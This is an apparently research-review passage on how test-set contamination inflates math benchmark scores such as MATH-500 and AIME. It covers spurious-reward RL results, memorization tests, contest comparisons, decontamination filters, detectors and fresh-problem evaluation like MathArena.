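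New contest problems are a fairer substitute than arithmetic. Shao and colleagues tested their models on AIME 2025, which took place after the models' training data ended. Training with correct rewards had a clear advantage over training with the other rewards, which changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. This suggests that much of the gain on older tests depended on the models' exposure to those tests. But AIME 2025 is very hard for these models, and their low starting scores make the effect of a better habit harder to see. New problems about as hard as those in MATH-500 would be a better test.

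### The fit between model and task

In *Mirage or Method?*, Haoze Wu, Cheng Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate familiarity with a task from exposure to its test problems. They looked for uncontaminated tasks on which a model already had a high pass@k, and found two in KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning puzzles that rely little on prior knowledge. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on other logic puzzles, using either correct or random rewards.

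| Model and test | Before | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, KOR-Bench Operation | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Llama, KOR-Bench Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Qwen, KOR-Bench Cipher | 4.8% | 3.6% | 20.4% |
| Llama, KOR-Bench Cipher | 8.4% | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5% | 10.2% | 42.6% |

Neither model could complete the Operation problems when given part of the text, yet random rewards helped both. On Cipher, where both models were weak, correct rewards worked but random ones did not. Haoze Wu and colleagues conclude that strong initial ability, not contamination, determines whether a poor reward helps. SynLogic is an exception in their results, since random rewards added 8.7 points even though Qwen could hardly do the task.

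The Operation results show that random rewards can work without contamination, but they don't rule out that contamination contributed to the gain on MATH-500, where Qwen's high pass@k could itself be due to contamination. Some of the gain may also come from starting at an artificially low score. Rewarding only the answer format raised Qwen's Operation score by 10 points, so the base model had probably been losing points for formatting. The same problem affects the MATH-500 results. Haoze Wu and colleagues measured 40.8% for Qwen2.5-7B before training and 57.5% after random rewards, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% with no training. Training on a single selected problem gave 65.2%, which would be almost no gain over 64.6%.

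This objection applies less to Llama's result, because its developers had already trained it to follow instructions. Random, incorrect and format rewards all raised its Operation score by 8 to 10 points. But all three gains are measured from the same baseline score, so if that score was low by chance, it could have inflated all of them.

### Later evidence

Follow-up work increasingly attributes these gains to both the algorithm's bias and what the model already knows. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that, under random rewards, GRPO's limits on updates make a model more confident and its answers less varied. It also warns that the model can become confident in poor solutions, so this effect can't replace a real reward.

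*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the contamination account by identifying specific layers through which training with poor rewards appears to switch Qwen from reasoning to recall. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. The model could also improve on a question because it had learned to use the answer box or started writing code, so this method partly assumes the contamination it is meant to show.

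Shao and colleagues have also changed their emphasis. In 2025 they suggested that training brought out useful reasoning learned in pretraining, but left open how this happened. In their February 2026 revision, they emphasize the bias in GRPO and say that large gains from random rewards on Qwen do not reflect genuine improvements in capability. They still recommend testing new methods on several model families.

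Several causes probably contributed. GRPO's bias accounts for the consistent direction of the change, and the low baseline made the gains look larger. Better habits and memorized answers could also have added to them. The published experiments don't show how much each cause contributed on MATH-500. A strong model with fully public training data would help, because researchers could check which problems and solutions it had seen. OLMo 2 has public data, but it was too weak at mathematics to settle the question. Its 7-billion-parameter base model scored only 9.0% on MATH-500 before training.

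### Random rewards as a control

Researchers can measure what a reward teaches without settling this dispute. They can train a second copy of the same model with random rewards, score both copies in the same way, and take the difference. Subtracting cancels out the score before training and any improvement in formatting that both copies share.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than training it with random rewards. In Haoze Wu and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B, correct rewards led random ones by 13.5 points on MATH-500 and 32.4 on SynLogic. The models learned something from correct rewards in each case, and apparently much more on SynLogic's unfamiliar puzzles.

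The control isn't perfect. Random rewards lowered Llama's MATH-500 score from 32.5% to 26.8%, so the 11.8-point difference between correct and random rewards is nearly twice the actual gain of 6.1 points. Correct rewards may also be better than random ones at drawing out memorized answers, which would inflate the difference on a contaminated test. The effect of random rewards can also differ in direction between training runs, so a useful control needs several training seeds.

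## Which benchmarks have models already seen, and how is that known?

Qwen's base models have almost certainly seen many of the problems in MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. This affects more than Qwen's own models, because DeepSeek's small distilled models and most of the other models compared so far started from Qwen base models. The evidence is weaker for other model families. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers infer what a model has seen from how it behaves. They check whether it can finish a problem from the opening words, whether it does better on old contests than on new ones, and whether its score falls when someone rewrites the problems.

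### Finishing a problem from its opening words

A model trained on a problem many times can sometimes continue it word for word. Mingqi Wu and colleagues cut each problem after 40%, 60% or 80% of its length and gave models the opening as plain text, with greedy decoding. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly and then worked out the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

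The table shows how often models reproduced the remainder exactly after seeing 60% of a problem.

| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 42.2% | 20.0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 33.7% | 13.3% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6% | 48.2% | 33.3% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

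The Qwen base models can recite the popular older tests but not AIME 2025 or Minerva Math. Minerva Math dates from 2022, so a benchmark's age doesn't reliably show whether a model has memorized it.

Tu and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to check whether Qwen is simply good at guessing how questions end. Given the first 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 12.5% of the questions exactly, Qwen2.5-32B 23.1% and a Llama model 19.9%, so Qwen has no consistent advantage outside mathematics. But contest problems are more formulaic than trivia, as Tu and colleagues acknowledge, and a model with extra mathematical training could be better at predicting them. AIME 2025 is a better control because its problems are in the same style as those in AIME 2024.

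Models can sometimes guess the ending of a math problem. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) audited the completion test on seven instruction-tuned or distilled models. When the models are given the first 60% of each problem, 36% of MATH-500 problems have eight words or fewer left to complete. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came close to the original wording on 31.5% of these, but on only 5.5% of the problems with at least 25 words left. Anand also ran the test on AIME 2025 and on AIME 2026, which took place after all seven models were released, so any success on AIME 2026 is a false alarm. Given 80% of the text, the models still matched 6.2% of the AIME 2026 endings exactly, because many AIME problems end in a stock request such as "Find m+n." Given 40% or 60% of the text, they matched none.

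Wu and colleagues' results from showing models 80% of each problem are unreliable, because even Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems at that length. Their results at 60% are much more reliable.

To separate memory from guessable endings, Anand counted a MATH-500 problem as memorized only if a model came close to the original wording and models from other families typically did not. By this measure, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had memorized 11.4% of the problems, and no model outside the Qwen2.5 family exceeded 1.6% at the same threshold. This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5's training data contained something the others' did not, or contained it more often. The 11.4% is probably too low, because the measure excludes problems that every family has memorized along with those that have guessable endings. Problems memorized by every family may be common. Anand searched OLMo 2's public training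 data for a 25-word passage from the middle of each MATH-500 problem that was long enough, and found it for 77 of 219.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also suggests that exposure extends beyond Qwen. It reports contamination scores on MATH of 45.9% for Qwen3-4B, 51.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 70.8% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct, against about 15% for Pythia-1.4B, an older model used as the baseline. The signal disappeared on a version of GSM8K that redefined the arithmetic operators but kept the rest of the wording. The paper concludes that all the newer models had partly seen MATH and GSM8K. Some of the gap could reflect ability, however, because newer models may handle unseen mathematical text better than Pythia. The scores also aren't comparable with Wu and colleagues' completion rates.

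A model's failure to complete benchmark problems is weak evidence that it hasn't seen them, because later training can hide what the base model memorized. Qwen3-14B-Base completes 43.6% of MATH-500, but Qwen3-14B, the finished model, completes only 7.4%. In Anand's tests, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model completed only 2.6%, although it started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which completes 54.6%. Further training may have erased the memorized problems, or it may only have made the model less likely to continue a text, in which case the model could still benefit from having seen the problems.

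Frontier models are even harder to test this way. *KMMMU* (2026), which presents a benchmark of Korean exam questions, gave three of them the first 35% of each question, sometimes with the exam's name and year as a hint. The models usually didn't try to continue the text faithfully. The paper reports no strong evidence of memorization, but the test provides little evidence either way when a model doesn't try to recite the question.

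### From recall to a higher score

If a model can reproduce the rest of a problem from its opening, that shows it has seen the text, but not that this raised its score. The model might have solved the problem anyway, or it might have memorized the question but not the solution. Given the first 60% of each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of 6 but answered only 4 of the 30 correctly, so it failed to solve at least two of the problems it had reproduced.

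Wu and colleagues also measured how often models reached the correct answer from part of a problem. These scores are averages of 16 attempts.

| Model and contest | Full problem | First 80% | First 60% | First 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 18.3% | 13.8% | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 6.9% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 12.3% | 4.6% | 1.9% | 0% |

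On AIME 2024, the base model keeps about three quarters of its score when it is given only 40% of each problem. Most AIME problems can't be solved from so little text, so the model must be recalling the rest of the question, the answer or both. On AIME 2025, its accuracy drops to zero with the same truncation.

This is good evidence that memory contributes to the AIME 2024 score, but it doesn't show how much. Given the full text, the model might have solved some of the same problems even if it had never seen them. The Instruct version's score falls to zero at 40%, which again could mean either that it has forgotten the problems or that it no longer continues unfinished text.

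Measuring how test set contamination affects scores requires models that differ only in their exposure to the test set. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained such models from scratch, with 34 to 344 million parameters and 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set in their training data. With up to 10 copies, scores stayed near those of the uncontaminated models. At around 100 copies, they jumped almost to the maximum.

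A single copy made the models much better at predicting the reference solutions. By the team's extrapolation, almost all of them predicted the solutions better than they could have after any amount of training on clean text. A test based on text prediction can therefore detect exposure that has hardly affected the score.

The threshold of 100 copies probably doesn't apply to commercial models. The largest model in the experiment trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so 100 copies of the 1.4-million-token test set made up about 2% of its data. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, they would make up 0.014%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that training on more fresh text weakens the effect of contamination, but that larger models benefit more from the same number of copies. Commercial models are much larger and train on far more text, so the two effects work against each other.

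The experiment also doesn't test models that can already solve some of the problems, which is the case that matters most for reasoning models. Without contamination, its tiny models could solve almost no MATH problems, so they gained only by reciting solutions. A stronger model that already solves a problem half the time might need only a hint of the right approach, and a few exposures could be enough to provide it.

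The gain also depended on sampling temperature. With 1,000 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of 40, to the level of the uncontaminated models. One unlikely token can lead a model away from a long memorized solution. If larger models behave similarly, greedy decoding favors contaminated models.

### Old and new editions of a contest

Comparing a model's scores on two editions of a contest measures accuracy directly and works for closed models too, but one edition may be harder. Balunovic and colleagues adjust for this using human results. If the top 10% of contestants scored at least 60% in 2024 and at least 50% in 2025, a model that scores 50% in 2025 should score about 60% in 2024. A much higher 2024 score suggests exposure to the 2024 problems.

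Most models scored 10 to 20 points above this expectation on AIME 2024. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, exceeded it by nearly 60 points. The gaps were much smaller on the Harvard–MIT tournament, and Balunovic and colleagues attribute this to the tournament's lower profile. QwQ-32B-Preview is the most convincing case of a model having already seen the problems, because every model took the same two exams and a harder 2025 exam would not explain why one model's gap was so much larger than the others'.

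The smaller margins depend on the assumption that a change in difficulty affects models and people alike. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal et al., 2025) provides a way to test this assumption. Phi-4-reasoning is a 14-billion-parameter model that Microsoft fine-tuned on solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is the same model after a short phase of reinforcement learning. Microsoft removed AIME 2024 problems from the fine-tuning data and finalized the data before AIME 2025 took place.

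| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 74.6% | 63.1% | 11.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 81.3% | 78.0% | 3.3 |
| o1 | 74.6% | 71.4% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7% | 70.4% | 8.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 69.3% | 51.5% | 17.8 |

Phi-4-reasoning and o1 have the same score on AIME 2024, but Phi-4-reasoning's score falls 8 points further. The human adjustment would make Phi-4-reasoning look more contaminated than o1, even though its developers had filtered the 2024 problems out of its training data.

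The filter may have missed paraphrases, and the base model or the teacher may have seen the problems. Neither possibility explains why Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which inherits any such exposure, falls by only 3.3 points. Microsoft picked its checkpoint for the best AIME 2024 score, which should if anything make the fall larger. The 2024 scores are averages of only five runs, so the falls have standard errors of 1 to 3 points. The difference from o1 is only about two standard errors, and the difference between the two Phi models is about three. The size of a model's fall is evidently a poor measure of its contamination.

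Abdin and colleagues also tested models on every AIME from 1983 to 2025, and most did substantially worse on the 1994 and 2025 exams than on the others. The 1994 problems have been public for decades, so lack of exposure probably doesn't explain the low scores on them. Some exams seem to be harder for models regardless of exposure. Human scores from 1994 would show whether people also struggled that year. If they did, the adjustment could still work. Until someone checks, part of the 10 to 20 points could be due to the 2025 exam being harder for models than for people.

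Models may also score lower on harder exams because they run out of tokens before finishing. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that a model with training data up to July 2024 scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% on AIME 2025. The paper attributes the drop to reasoning that never reached a conclusion. The model finished 62.0% of the older problems but only 11 of the 30 new ones, and it got all 11 right. Memory could still explain part of the drop, because recognizing a problem could help a model finish it.

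The model gave the correct answer to 6.6% of the older problems that it failed to finish, which the paper attributes to partial memorization of answers. On AIME 2025 it got none of its 19 unfinished problems right, which the paper takes as confirmation. But at a 6.6% rate, the model would still get all 19 wrong 27% of the time.

New contests can also contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 problems. They found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 from the Harvard–MIT tournament. For example, someone had asked on Quora in which bases $b$ does $b + 7$ divide $9b + 7$. Since $9b + 7 = 9(b+7) - 56$, this happens exactly when $b + 7$ divides 56, and a model that has seen this step has already seen most of the solution to the first problem of AIME 2025.

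Balunovic and colleagues say that these eight problems are mostly easier ones and do not affect the overall results. All eight are among the first ten questions of their exam, so leading models would probably solve them anyway. That argument is weaker for small models, which get most of their points from easy questions. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model solves fewer than seven AIME 2025 problems on average, so having seen some of those eight could raise its score considerably.

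### Rewriting the problems

Researchers can also change a known problem's wording or numbers so that a memorized solution no longer fits. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems, their contaminated models' scores fell to almost zero. The same happened when they kept the wording and changed the numbers.

The best-known benchmarks that imitate or alter existing problems date from 2024 and 2025, and the models tested in the original studies are long outdated. GSM1k consists of new grade-school problems written to resemble GSM8K, and Balunovic and colleagues cite it as evidence that GSM8K was contaminated. GSM-Symbolic turns GSM8K problems into templates whose names and numbers can be changed. MATH-Perturb modifies difficult MATH problems, sometimes so that the original method no longer works. VAR-MATH replaces the numbers in contest problems with variables and tests a model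 on several versions of each problem.

Balunovic and colleagues object that rewritten problems still rely on the same reasoning patterns as the originals, so a model that has memorized a method keeps its advantage. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may be an example, since it can recite much of MATH-500 but still did well when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers. A model whose score holds steady on rewritten problems may therefore still have seen the originals.

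A lower score on rewritten problems is also ambiguous, because rewriting can make a problem harder. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 automatic changes to the text of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 problems. Among the eight models tested, the frontier models mostly did well, though Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average across the changes, and up to 100% on some.

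Refusals have nothing to do with memorization, and much of the remaining drop in scores may not either. The paper describes models that got stuck in unproductive reasoning or failed to process the altered text, which could also happen on a new problem. The drop is therefore weak evidence that some open models had memorized AIME, though it is good evidence that they are fragile.

How to interpret a drop in accuracy on altered problems depends on the type of change. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition on predicting when a model's answers will hold up, uses several types and reports that they lower the accuracy of frontier models. Renaming the variables doesn't change the mathematics, so a large drop would suggest that the model depends on the exact text. Adding plausible but irrelevant information also tests whether the model can ignore it. Removing a premise makes the problem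 unsolvable, and a model can fail to notice that whether or not it has seen the original.

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), an entry to the competition, found that models tend to fail on the same rewritten problems. It compared the official labels, which record whether a model's answer held up when the problem was rewritten. In all 20 cases where two of four open models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed. The paper concludes that robustness behaves as a property of the problem, and uses the problem's difficulty to predict it.

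This suggests that difficulty matters more than what a particular model has memorized. The evidence is limited, because the official data has only 71 labels for 36 problems and one type of change largely determines them. Models that had all memorized the same well-known problems would also tend to agree.

Researchers could separate memory from difficulty by rewriting new problems in the same way as old ones. Let $A$ be a model's accuracy on the original problems and $A'$ its accuracy on the rewritten ones. The extra loss on the old problems is

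$$M = (A_{\text{old}} - A'_{\text{old}}) - (A_{\text{new}} - A'_{\text{new}}).$$

Suppose rewriting the problems lowers a model's score from 80% to 60% on an old contest and from 70% to 58% on a contest held after its training data ended. The model can't have memorized the newer problems, so the 12-point drop there must have another cause. The drop on the old contest is 8 points larger, and memorization may explain the difference. The changes in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* would work for this comparison with any model whose training data ends between the two contests.

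This estimate would be too low if memorized methods still help on the rewritten problems. It could be wrong in either direction if the old and new problems differ in difficulty, since rewriting may lower a model's score more on problems it can barely solve. With 30 problems per contest, 8 points is only two or three answers, so a convincing result would need several contests of each kind.

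## Can contamination from later training stages be found afterwards?

The completion tests in the previous section work best on base models, so they mostly reveal problems that a model saw in pretraining. Test problems can also enter the training data during SFT and RL, where the datasets are much smaller and consist largely of problems with answers. For most models, only the developer can search that data for test problems. Other investigators can only look for traces in the finished model.

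### How test problems get in

Many SFT and RL datasets for math draw on public collections of contest problems. One of the largest, NuminaMath, includes past AMC and AIME problems. Other groups have built further datasets from it by filtering the problems and generating new solutions. A developer who combines several of these datasets can include the same test problem more than once without noticing.

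In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe such a case at Amazon. They assembled nine million SFT examples from 17 public datasets and searched them for problems from recent AIME and HMMT contests and a science benchmark. They confirmed 68 matches, mostly AIME 2024 problems copied word for word or with slight formatting changes. They removed the matching examples and 600 borderline ones.

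Distillation may also introduce contamination in a less visible way. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B generated some of the solutions in those datasets, and the preview version of QwQ-32B had the most suspicious AIME 2024 score in the previous section. A teacher model that has memorized a test problem could reproduce it when prompted for new problems, or supply an answer it could not have worked out. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues, plausibly but without measuring the effect, that distilled samples can still point toward the right answers after a developer has removed the original questions.

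A test problem can contaminate RL training even without a written solution, because RL rewards correct answers to any problem in the training pool. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) found verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the logic benchmark ZebraLogic in an RL dataset for the open model Olmo 3. Olmo's developers had reported scores on that benchmark and have since fixed the error.

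### Searching the training data

The standard filter looks for shared n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for 8-grams from 208 benchmarks. It acknowledges that the search will not find paraphrased or translated problems.

The first problem of AIME 2025 shows why. It asks for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, those numbers equal b + 7 and 9b + 7, so the Quora question in the previous section, about when b + 7 divides 9b + 7, is almost the same problem. But the two have no eight-word sequence in common.

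Small edits can cause the filter to miss a match. A 40-word problem contains 33 sequences of eight words, and changing one word in the middle changes eight of them. Three well-spaced edits leave only nine sequences, or 27%, unchanged. Chang and colleagues' basic filter, which they used for most non-math benchmarks, removes an example only if at least half of the sampled sequences match.

Embedding searches can find many matches that n-gram searches miss. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For the math contests, Chang and colleagues ran an exhaustive 8-gram search and an embedding search, and manually checked every training example that the embedding model rated as very similar to a test problem. The 8-gram search found 26 of the 68 matches, and the embedding search found the other 42. Most of the 68 were close copies,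 so the 8-gram search must have missed some that were only lightly reformatted.

Embeddings also rate different problems on the same topic as similar, so someone has to check the candidates. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA automates this step. N-gram and embedding searches produce a shortlist of pairs, and a language model judges whether each is a copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer or method, or merely similar in style. NVIDIA tested the judge on more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, mixed with a similar number of uncontaminated texts on the same subjects. The judge identified 87.5% of the altered command-line tasks and 79.1% of the altered science questions, with one false alarm. These error rates are good, but the test did not include mathematics, and real contamination may take forms that NVIDIA did not create.

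Developers often report contamination as a share of the training data, which makes it look negligible. *K2-Horizon* calls it rare because even in the worst-affected dataset, the SFT reasoning data, only 0.026% of documents matched a test item. NVIDIA removed about 0.09% of its post-training samples, but these matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of those it checked. The share of test questions matched is more informative for judging how far to trust a score.

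### Different wording, same solution

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training examples that were semantic duplicates of test problems, meaning that learning to solve the example is enough to solve the problem, however different the wording. They used embeddings to search all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data, then had a language model judge the closest matches. They found duplicates for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises.

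The published decontamination methods tested on the duplicates each removed at most 6.5% of them. Combined, the methods removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

These low rates partly reflect a broad definition of contamination. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, a routine exercise in any large collection of code. A filter that removed every example of it would remove ordinary practice material. The mathematical equivalent would be to remove every problem that uses the same trick as an AIME problem.

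Still, training on semantic duplicates can raise a benchmark score without a similar gain elsewhere. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this with 250 problems from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. They replaced 500 of 10,000 clean SFT examples with rewrites of half the MuSR problems, four per problem. After ten passes through this data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the problems than the same models trained on clean data. On a related benchmark of detective stories, the contaminated Olmo model did not improve and one of the two Qwen models improved modestly.

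The Olmo result is weak evidence that the gain was specific to MuSR, because Olmo was close to guessing on the detective stories. The experiment also gives little information about the size of the effect on AIME, where problems probably have less in common with each other than MuSR's do. But it shows that contamination can raise a model's scores on test problems that were not in its training data in any form, which makes contamination harder to detect.

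### How detectors work

Most detectors rely on likelihood. Pretraining and SFT raise the probability that a model gives to its training text, so unusually high probability suggests that the model has seen the text before. The simplest detector calculates the average loss over a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A low loss counts as evidence of exposure. Variants called Min-K% and Max-K% use only the least or most likely tokens. Another method, LiRA, compares the loss with that of a reference model, which corrects for text that any model would find easy to predict.

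An order test checks whether a model gives a benchmark's questions a higher probability in their published order than in shuffled orders. A model that has never seen the benchmark should not systematically favor the published order. If an evaluator shuffles the questions 99 times, there is a 1% chance that such a model gives the published order a higher probability than all 99 shuffled ones. This known false-alarm rate is an advantage, but the test works only if the model trained on the questions in their published order. Developers normally shuffle individual problems in SFT and RL, which would remove this evidence.

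Performance-based tests such as ConStat, from 2024, use accuracy instead. ConStat checks whether a model does better on a benchmark than its results on reworded or comparable problems would predict, and uses other models to adjust for differences in difficulty. It needs no token probabilities, so it also works on closed models, and it directly measures how much contamination inflates the score. Like the rewriting tests in the previous section, it can miss contamination that also helps on the comparison problems.

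### What happens to the evidence after more training

In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated models to test ten contamination detectors. They added half the problems from each of six benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, to the SFT data with solutions from a stronger model. They held out the other half for comparison. After SFT, they trained the models with ordinary RL on clean problems.

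They measured each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random seen problem as more suspicious than a random unseen one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing gives 50%. The table shows averages over the six benchmarks for models trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The last two columns convert these averages into the share of seen problems that a detector would catch if it wrongly flagged 5% of unseen ones, assuming its scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups.

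| Detector | AUROC after SFT | AUROC after RL | Caught after SFT | Caught after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 89.1% | 80.1% | 54% | 33% |
| Loss | 75.5% | 61.3% | 25% | 11% |
| Max-K% | 69.8% | 52.4% | 18% | 6% |

LiRA holds up best, but it needs data similar to the model's training data, which outsiders often lack. After RL, Max-K% is indistinguishable from guessing, since a useless detector's average would typically fall within about 3 points of 50%. The loss detector still does slightly better than chance. In a longer RL run of 156 steps, the detectors that need no reference model fell to near chance.

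Much of the score inflation survived RL while the evidence of contamination faded, so the models had not simply forgotten the problems. Before RL, the contaminated Qwen model scored 8.8 points higher on average than one trained on clean SFT data. Wang and colleagues report that 7.1 points of inflation remained after RL, but that figure compares the contaminated model after RL with the clean model before RL. When both models have had clean RL, the gap is 5.0 points. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap shrank from 7.4 to 6.3 points. Wang and colleagues trace the fading to a standard part of many RL algorithms, so it can happen even when a developer isn't trying to hide anything.

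They also contaminated reasoning models that had already finished training. Average scores rose by 3 to 12 points across four models, and almost every detector performed close to chance. LiRA averaged 60%. The models had become more confident on both the seen and unseen problems, so comparing the two halves did little to reveal the contamination. This resembles the MuSR result, where training on half a benchmark also helped with the other half.

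Real audits are probably harder than this experiment. Wang and colleagues knew which half of each benchmark the model had seen, and the two halves were equally difficult on average. If a model trained on all of AIME 2024, there is no unseen half, so an auditor would have to compare its AIME 2024 score with its score on another year's contest.

Wang and colleagues cite Bordt and colleagues (2024), who showed that the inflation from contaminated pretraining data diminishes as pretraining continues. This is consistent with the inflation surviving in Wang and colleagues' models, because the SFT and RL that follow pretraining involve far less text, so contamination late in the pipeline has less time to fade.

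### Detectors for the RL stage

Likelihood tests can also miss contamination that occurs during RL. RL rewards a correct final answer without training the model to reproduce a particular text, so the loss on a test problem may not fall.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, look for a narrowing of the model's behavior instead. Their method, Self-Critique, asks the model to solve a problem, then shows it that solution and asks for a different one. If the model trained on the problem, it should find it harder to leave its usual path. At each token, they calculate the entropy

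$$H_t = -\sum_v p(v \mid x_{<t})\log p(v \mid x_{<t}),$$

which is low when the model is almost certain what comes next. This gives one sequence of entropies for each solution, $E_1$ and $E_2$. The contamination score is

$$\cos(E_1,E_2)\times\frac{\min(|E_1|,|E_2|)}{\max(|E_1|,|E_2|)},$$

where the cosine measures how similar the sequences are, after padding the shorter one with zeros, and the fraction penalizes a difference in length. If the second solution is half as long as the first, the score can't exceed 0.5.

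Tao and colleagues tested whether contamination from RL can be detected by adding half of AIME 2024, half of AIME 2025 and some logic puzzles to RL training data. They report that existing detectors performed close to chance and that a new detector, Self-Critique, improved the AUROC by up to 30%. That maximum should be treated with caution because each AIME contest provides only 15 seen and 15 unseen problems. With so few, the AUROC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard error of about 11 points. Self-Critique also needs the model's probabilities for every possible next token, which providers of closed models generally don't release.

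In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) look for contamination in a model's internal layers instead of its output. They find that contamination during RL makes the internal representations more sensitive to small changes in the input, among other differences, and that combining these signals detects contamination better than output-based methods do. Outsiders can use this method only on models with public weights.

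Contamination during RL may also affect scores less. When Wang and colleagues added test problems only to the RL data, the average score changed by −0.8 points for Qwen and +2.2 for Llama, compared with clean RL. Their RL runs were short, so contamination could have a larger effect in a longer run.

### What developers disclose

Because detectors are unreliable, readers depend heavily on what developers say about their data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes its decontamination pipeline in enough detail for Spiesberger and colleagues to reproduce it. The pipeline removed 0.8% of their semantic duplicates of CodeForces problems and 0.04% of those of MBPP problems. A simple 13-gram filter, which OpenAI used for GPT-3, removed 6.1% and 0.1%, respectively. The comparison covers only programming problems, and only semantic duplicates, so it doesn't show how well Anthropic's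 pipeline removes copies of AIME problems.

A developer's filters can also fail without anyone noticing for some time. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the problem text for some tasks in that coding benchmark.

*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), an audit of what open models disclose, found details about benchmark exposure scattered across model cards, dataset cards and figure captions. Olmo 3's developers used spurious rewards to check some versions of the model for contamination on benchmarks including AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. A rise in score under these rewards counts as a sign of exposure, although the KOR-Bench results suggest that scores can rise even without exposure.

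The audit also found that the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench was used for both validation during RL and the final evaluation. Searching the training data won't reveal this kind of influence. The disclosure for MegaMath, a public math dataset, is easier to verify. Its developers released the benchmark files they filtered against, so anyone can repeat the search with a better method.

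## Do new or secret problems make the comparison fair?

Nobody can reliably tell what a finished model trained on, so some evaluators choose problems that it could not have trained on. MathArena uses new problems as they appear, FrontierMath keeps its own problems secret, and First Proof, a test run by research mathematicians, combines both approaches.

### Testing on each new contest

Balunovic and colleagues built MathArena around annual contests. The organizers already check their problems for originality, so an evaluator gets 30 or 40 new problems for free. The MathArena team copies the problems into a standard format, checks them for typing errors and runs the leading models soon after the contest. Each model makes four attempts at every problem, with the settings its developer recommends. The team evaluates each model only once per contest and does no tuning, so it can't pick settings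 that happen to suit the test. In 2025, testing more than 50 models on 162 problems cost about $2,000 in fees to model providers.

The leaderboard puts a warning next to any model that came out after the contest, since its developer could have trained on the problems. By late 2025 most of the top models had this warning. For example, GPT-5 ranked first on four contests held between February and May, but OpenAI released it in August.

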